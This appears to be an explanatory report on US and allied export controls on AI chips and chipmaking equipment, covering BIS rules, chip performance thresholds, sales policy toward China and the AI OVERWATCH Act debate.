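# Export controls and access restrictions on places that host advanced AI developers, data centres or chip factories

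## How export controls work and why a few places matter

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission, called an export licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Each licence covers a specific item going to a specific destination or user. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian products with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to artificial intelligence by restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

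Export controls matter for AI because a few countries and territories, here called host jurisdictions, hold nearly all the leading AI developers, large AI data centres and advanced chip factories. A government can restrict a host by limiting the chips and machines the host buys, the customers its factories sell to, or the computing power its companies rent from abroad. The United States writes most of the rules, though the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and China have their own.

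### The supply chain and its hosts

Most AI chip designs come from the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. The designers largely use software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence.

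Making chips takes specialised machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and other tools deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser ones. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of the other tools.

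The machines go to foundries, companies that manufacture chips for other firms to sell. The largest, Taiwan's TSMC, took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share was 64.4% for 2024 and 69.9% for 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts the next largest, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. If anything, these figures understate TSMC's position in AI, because they cover all the chips that foundries make, including those for phones. TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI.

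A processor is of little use without memory that can supply it with data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and sits beside the processor, comes almost entirely from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging firms then join the processor and memory into one unit and test it. TSMC does much of this work, and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE also do some.

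The packaged chips go into data centres, most of them American. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that count includes buildings that do no AI work. AI cluster performance is a better measure, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's total and China 15%. That estimate is a year and a half old, and construction has been very fast since. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion.

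The law treats the ownership of AI hardware differently from its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that hardware is outside the United States.

Finally, developers use the data centres to train AI models. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used in frontier training.

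No host controls the whole supply chain. Taiwan cannot make advanced chips without Dutch and American machines, and the United States designs chips that it mostly cannot yet make at home. China comes closest to having every stage within its borders, but its factories and toolmakers trail the leaders. So almost every host depends on a supplier in another jurisdiction, whose government can put conditions on the sale.

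### How a US control is built

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on commercial technology. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

BIS identifies sensitive items by code. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, including high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The codes are based on technical measurements, so a company can work out for itself whether a new product falls under them.

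BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, lists its members, which include China, Iran and North Korea as well as countries with almost no AI industry, such as Haiti and Eritrea. Macau is not a member, but the chip rules apply to it as if it were. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain US partners, and countries in either group are exempt from some of the chip rules.

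Until 19 November 2026, exporting advanced AI chips to about 40 countries required a US licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect that day added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the US government never enforced.

The identity of the buyer can trigger a licence requirement even in a friendly country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. In September 2025 it extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Weeks later BIS (2025) suspended that extension for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it renews the suspension. For AI chips, a headquarters test also applies worldwide, so a Frankfurt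 subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

End use is the hardest of these facts to check. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the data centre gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of remote access. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them. The requirement applies when the seller knows that the data centre provides this much access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS presumes the seller knew if the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers.

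Exporters who need a licence can still ship their goods if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one. BIS also announces how it will judge applications, and this policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it, which in practice comes close to a ban. Case-by-case review has no default. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips bound for D:5 countries and Macau, or for companies from those places, and a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a licence.

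In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its presumption of denial for some chip exports to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 shipped from the United States to China or Macau. The seller must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers.

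### Measuring a chip

Code 3A090 relies on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

AI arithmetic consists mostly of repeating one step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). MacTOPS is the peak number of these steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

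Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. When the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest is used. Datasheets often advertise a doubled speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but TPP doesn't count this higher speed.

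The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the area includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Dividing 15,824 by the H100's die area of about 814 square millimetres gives about 19.4. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

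| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 is more than three times over the limit on both measures. The density limit stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting up a chip. If a designer cut the H100 into four small chips and sold them as a set, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so paragraph a would still apply. A slow chip on a large piece of silicon does escape the controls. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 814 square millimetres has a density of about 2.5 and meets none of the four rows. But it delivers an eighth of an H100's performance from the same area of silicon, so building a data centre with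 such chips is expensive.

Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The January 2026 policy for China therefore sets a ceiling for each, 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth.

BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. The remote-access limit in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, Stanford HAI puts the world's total AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

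### One chip from Taiwan

US law applies to an H100 chip made by TSMC in Taiwan and sent directly to a buyer in Shanghai, even though the chip never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. The version for AI chips, as set out in the November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has a product test and a destination test.

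To meet the product test, the chip must fall under a listed code, as the H100 does, and derive from American technology. It meets the second requirement if its designer used controlled US software, or if any "major component" of the factory is itself the product of controlled US technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One such etching machine on TSMC's production line is enough, even if it was built in Japan from the listed US technology. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world contains equipment of this kind.

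The destination test depends on what the seller knows. A sale to Shanghai meets it because China is in Group D:5. A sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt also meets it, under the headquarters test, but a sale to a German company for its own use in Frankfurt does not.

Our chip meets both tests, so it needs a US licence. Under the January 2026 policy, only exports from the United States are eligible for case-by-case review, and direct shipments from abroad remain under presumed denial. The H100 therefore has a better chance of reaching Shanghai if it first goes to the United States, where an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the batch.

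A stricter version of the rule covers companies that BIS marks with "footnote 4" on the Entity List. If one of these companies is the buyer or has any other part in the deal, any chip derived from the listed US technology needs a licence, regardless of its performance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how BIS applied this to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries need a BIS licence to deliver chips to them, even chips that the companies designed themselves.

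### Why governments restrict a host

The oldest reason for export controls is to deny a rival military capability. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. But the same chip can train a weapons model or a shopping assistant, and its specifications do not show which it will train, so controls imposed for this reason have to cover a great deal of civilian business.

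Preserving a technical lead is a broader aim, since it applies even where nobody can point to a military use. It can also support opposite policies. The 2023 rule cited American leadership in science and technology while tightening the controls, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's "technological superiority" while loosening them. Tightening makes sense if the lead will last longer when the rival goes without chips, and loosening makes sense if the lead can survive some sales to the rival, provided American customers are served first. The conditions placed on those sales make sense only under the assumption behind loosening.

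Some hosts face restrictions because of the risk of diversion, which means moving a controlled item from its approved destination or user to a forbidden one. This risk is the stated ground for the new licence requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS found an unacceptable risk of chips going from these countries to China and other countries of concern. The argument does not require accusing the five governments of hostile intentions. Remote access raises a related problem, in which the chips stay where they are but people in other countries use their computing power.

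Another reason for export controls is bargaining power, though governments are less open about it. A country that controls something others need can trade access to it for concessions on other matters. Political scientists call this "weaponized interdependence", which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

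### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

The term "weaponised interdependence" comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Their paper of that name (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than anyone else. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power around, because countries that trade with each other can all hurt each other. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

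Their clearest example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 it and Europe forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, according to a review in Lawfare. To use a hub this way, a state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could compel American internet companies to hand over information but had no legal means of cutting other countries off from the internet.

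Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, but their theory fits AI chips well. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington the legal means to use a hub in Taiwan as a chokepoint. The panopticon effect appears in the newer rules. Applicants under the January 2026 policy must list remote users from China and seven other places, and the November rule requires sellers to find out who uses foreign data centres as customers.

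### Two standing objections

Critics of export controls have long argued that they speed up substitution. Buyers who cannot get the American product have a strong reason to make one or find one elsewhere, and the seller loses revenue that would have funded its next generation of products. After the October 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and intended to keep these controls focused. Its licensing policy partly addresses the problem by reviewing applications for some items case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

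The theory of hubs faces the same difficulty. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, to whom Farrell and Newman were responding, expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. If they are right, each use of a chokepoint shortens the time it stays effective. How much that matters depends on how long a substitute takes to build, which may be very different for a lithography machine than for a chip design.

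The other objection is that controls alienate partners. The foreign direct product rule can bind companies with no presence in the United States, as American sanctions on Iran did when Donald Trump reimposed them in 2018. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said then that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Farrell and Newman expected the chokepoint in finance to work only as long as the United States and its allies agreed, and the allies hold more of the network in chips. The EUV machines are Dutch, the leading foundry is Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean. A partner that resents American rules can decline to adopt matching ones, or help its companies replace the American parts in their machines.

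## China: restricting a rival that has both AI developers and chip factories

Critics of export controls warn that buyers who cannot get American products will make their own, and China is better placed to do that than any other target of the controls. Its developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, train models close to the best in the world. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. The United States has therefore restricted both the chips that Chinese developers want to buy and the machines and memory that Chinese factories need to make replacements. Since 2025 it has changed its policy on the chips several times, and in December 2026 Congress was close to taking some control over that policy away from the president.

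### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that sellers would need a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or certain machines for making advanced chips. The rule also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if none of the goods involved were American. BIS would presume denial for most applications, but would review case by case those for chip factories in China owned by companies from the United States or partner countries.

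BIS justified the rule by arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and run the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The most specific evidence was that four of the 28 organisations had been on the Entity List since 2015 for involvement with supercomputers that US officials believed China used in nuclear explosive work. The rule came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, and BIS's reasons did not involve chatbots.

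Earlier controls of this kind mostly depended on what the seller knew about the buyer's plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that this no longer worked because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If a university laboratory may pass its results to a missile programme, an honest seller cannot tell which sales are dangerous. So BIS restricted chips based on their performance and applied the rule to all of China. It also gave little warning, later explaining that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines.

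### Nvidia designs below the line

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second requirement was meant to single out chips suited to large clusters, where thousands of processors work on one model.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds for restriction, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same processing power but a 400-gigabyte-per-second link, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower link. It could legally sell both to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the technical report it published in December 2024.

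In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and added the limit on performance density. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density limit would catch the A800 and H800. But dropping the link-speed test was enough to catch both, since each already scored above 4,800. The density limit was meant to block the next workaround, which was to split a chip into smaller ones.

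Nvidia then built the H20, the second time it had responded to new thresholds with a chip that fell just below them. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the next set of limits begins. Its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which the rules would have covered a chip of that speed. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for serving users.

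### December 2024: memory and factories

*Bureau of Industry and Security's Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing (2024)* next restricted a part China would need for its own AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor. A Chinese designer can have a processor made in China but still depends on South Korean and American companies for this memory.

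The same rule extended US authority over chipmaking machines built abroad. One new foreign direct product rule covers certain machines made with US technology, including some covered only because they contain chips made with that technology. Another applies to Chinese organisations, mostly companies linked to advanced chip production, that BIS marks with "footnote 5" on the Entity List.

The stated purpose of the controls had grown since 2022. BIS still cited weapons and surveillance, and added that advanced AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. It also named China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in itself, because the plan served the goal of a world-class military by 2049. This was in effect a reply to the objection that denying China chips encourages it to make its own. The United States can try to deny it the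 means of making them too, but that works only if the countries that make chipmaking machines and memory chips cooperate.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the government assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump, the Commerce Department began to issue them, according to Share Price Target's *US licenses Nvidia*. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

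On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials also urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a larger concession, allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200 and AMD to sell it the comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS press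 release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The licensing terms followed in January 2026. The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far over the limit; the B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited case-by-case review to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia could not use this review to sell a new chip designed for China. Buyers must screen their own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

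The government collects its 25% through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance when it changed the licensing policy. The chips have to enter the United States for testing, so the seller pays the duty there before they go on to China. Using a tariff has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

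### Approved chips and delivered chips

The US government normally keeps export licences confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records for AI chips. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. That many H200s would equal about 5% of world AI capacity, as Stanford HAI measures it.

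Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, all they had asked for. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

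The dates weaken that criticism somewhat. The Pentagon added three of the four companies to its list in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and restored it only in June, after BIS had issued the licences. But Tencent, whose share alone was 17%, joined the list in January 2025, well before its approval.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to the end of October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licences.

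The Chinese government caused much of the delay. Within days of Trump's announcement, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and why, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials were considering a rule that companies could import American chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents that the H200 was not permitted. According to Business Today, the first sales that China allowed took place in the quarter before August.

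China had reasons to be wary of buying American chips. Washington had stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within four months, and a developer that builds its data centres around American chips gives the United States a way to hurt it later. Every H200 order also takes a customer away from Huawei. But Chinese developers wanted the chips badly enough to request 3.4 million of them. Beijing therefore rationed purchases, letting in enough to help its developers without giving up on its chipmakers.

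### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The president can change chip policy through BIS without a vote in Congress, which is how the H200 went from nearly prohibited to licensable in about five weeks. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced ten days after Trump's H200 announcement, would limit that power. Its main provisions have changed several times.

| Version | Automatic ban on sales to China | Role of Congress |
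|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | All controlled data-centre chips, until 14 days after the government submits a security strategy | 30 days to block a licence |
| House committee, January 2026 | Adds a ban on Blackwell chips for at least two years | Can block a licence |
| Mast's proposed amendment, June 2026 | Chips above H200 level, with no end date, and all controlled data-centre chips until the strategy is ready | 30 days to block a licence, or 60 in summer |
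| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | The most advanced chips, for 18 months | Receives certifications before licences for lesser chips |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to send each application to two committees at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to certify that the buyer will not help the Chinese military, that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips, and that it will not reduce the US lead in total computing power. The bill would also cancel existing licences. Controlled chips would include those with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, such as the H20.

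Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, a procedure taken from the law on arms sales. But the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The review would make approvals slower and more public, while the automatic ban would bind the president directly.

The January committee vote was 42 to 2. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had publicly opposed the bill, and Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", warned that Congress "is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

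Mast's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), set out the ban most precisely. It defines a "restricted" chip as one with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200, at about 15,800 and 19.4, meets neither test. The text also restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the older, much lower limits on TPP and density. A company could therefore no longer avoid the ban by designing a new chip just below the higher limits, though a weaker chip might still fall below the older ones.

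The Senate added a milder version to its annual defence bill in July. This version would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and forbid blanket approvals, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions, Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. That left the two chambers to negotiate the matter. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to get the provisions removed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The year before, Nvidia had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers first claim on AI chips.

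Nvidia's position in Washington weakened sharply in 2026. The New York Times reported in October that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang, a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, and Huang said he never believed she was a spy. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to the defence bill targeting Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, but did not endorse the bill.

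On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for this. Eastland, who reported the agreement for Bloomberg, describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues described the revised ban as permanent. As of 4 December the final text was not public, and the bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips.

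### Evidence on the effect of the controls

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability, then measures how many months Chinese developers take to match each advance by an American model. Every frontier model from 2023 to January 2026 was American, and Epoch put the average delay over that period at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Stanford HAI compares models using votes from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese model by 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026. Votes on everyday questions don't distinguish well between models that both give good answers, so the small recent leads don't establish that the gap has nearly closed. Epoch AI's measure is the better guide to hard tasks.

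Neither measure isolates the effect of export controls. American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers can learn from American models once those models are public. The controls were in force for almost the whole period, which leaves little time without them for comparison.

Chinese developers have themselves linked the gap to chips more directly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese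 company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%. A company's admission of weakness in its own technical paper is fairly good evidence, although developers do have a motive to blame a lack of chips.

Huawei's output is harder to establish. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. He runs the agency that enforces the controls, so he had reason to choose a low estimate. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Estimates also differ because some count processor dies, and each 910C contains two. Huawei's early production figures overstate what Chinese factories could do, because the company used dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary. SMIC makes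 Huawei's newer dies with deep ultraviolet machines, which are slower and more expensive for this work than the extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot buy.

A 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, compared with 15,800 for an H200. By those figures, the 879,868 American chips that BIS approved would have supplied nearly twice the processing power of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

### Dependence or denial

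Supporters of selling AI chips to China argue that the country will eventually have good ones anyway, and that the United States can influence who makes them. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei will no longer face its strongest competitor at home. It can use the extra revenue to improve its chips, and Chinese developers will rewrite their software to run on them. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, and says Huang repeated it to Congress in December. Supporters also say that revenue from China pays for Nvidia's research.

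Supporters of denying H200s to China argue that selling them would give it advanced chips, which it cannot yet make in quantity. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, but they all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and its armed forces, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

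For the next year or two, the production figures favour denying China advanced chips. Trump's argument that sales cut demand for Chinese chips holds only if Huawei has chips it cannot sell. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese chip. Huawei's output is limited by shortages of chipmaking machines and memory, which more orders from Alibaba would not fix quickly.

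The argument about dependence also requires Beijing to let Chinese companies buy American chips. The Chinese government had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for decades before 2022, and when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing rationed it. Huawei therefore has a partly protected market even when American law allows sales, so a US ban adds less protection than Nvidia suggests.

The case for selling is harder to dismiss over a longer period. Chinese companies intensified their work on AI chips after 2022, and figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot show what that investment will produce by 2030. A developer that has moved its code to Huawei's chips also has less reason to switch back. The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on how large those sales are. China's H200 purchases made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, too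 little to decide the future of its research. But the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship would be worth $85 billion or more at the same assumed prices.

Chinese developers have also obtained American chips through smugglers and rented them in foreign data centres, so the seven-month gap reflects the controls as governments enforce them and may understate what a tighter system would do. None of these measurements shows whether the controls have held back the Chinese armed forces, which was the purpose BIS gave in 2022, and a lag in commercial models is at best indirect evidence about weapons.

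Mast's June amendment would require the Pentagon to report every year on how the Chinese military uses AI. Before general licensing could resume, the government would also have to determine whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, and how capable China's AI would be if it had only Chinese chips.

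## The Netherlands and Japan: restricting the machines that make chips

Huawei can sell only as many AI chips as its manufacturers can make, and their output depends on foreign machines. The hardest of these to replace come from the Netherlands and Japan. The United States can act alone to stop Applied Materials, an American company, from selling to a Chinese factory, but to stop the Dutch company ASML or the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, it has to persuade their governments or claim legal authority over goods made abroad. Since 2019 it has mostly used persuasion, keeping the legal claim as a fallback. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would set allies a deadline for adopting American restrictions and impose those restrictions on the companies of any ally that missed it.

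### Printing fine lines without EUV

Factories build a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, one machine coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and another machine develops the film. Other tools then etch the pattern into the material below or deposit new material. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for coating and developing machines, so its equipment stands next to ASML's in most advanced factories. It is also a major maker of etching and deposition tools.

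The finest line that a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

Line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture to 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

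A factory without EUV can get below 36 nanometres by splitting the pattern into two exposures. It prints every second line, then shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. Finer patterns take three or four exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, because a small error ruins the chip. The extra exposures also require more coating, etching and deposition, so a factory without EUV needs more tools for those steps.

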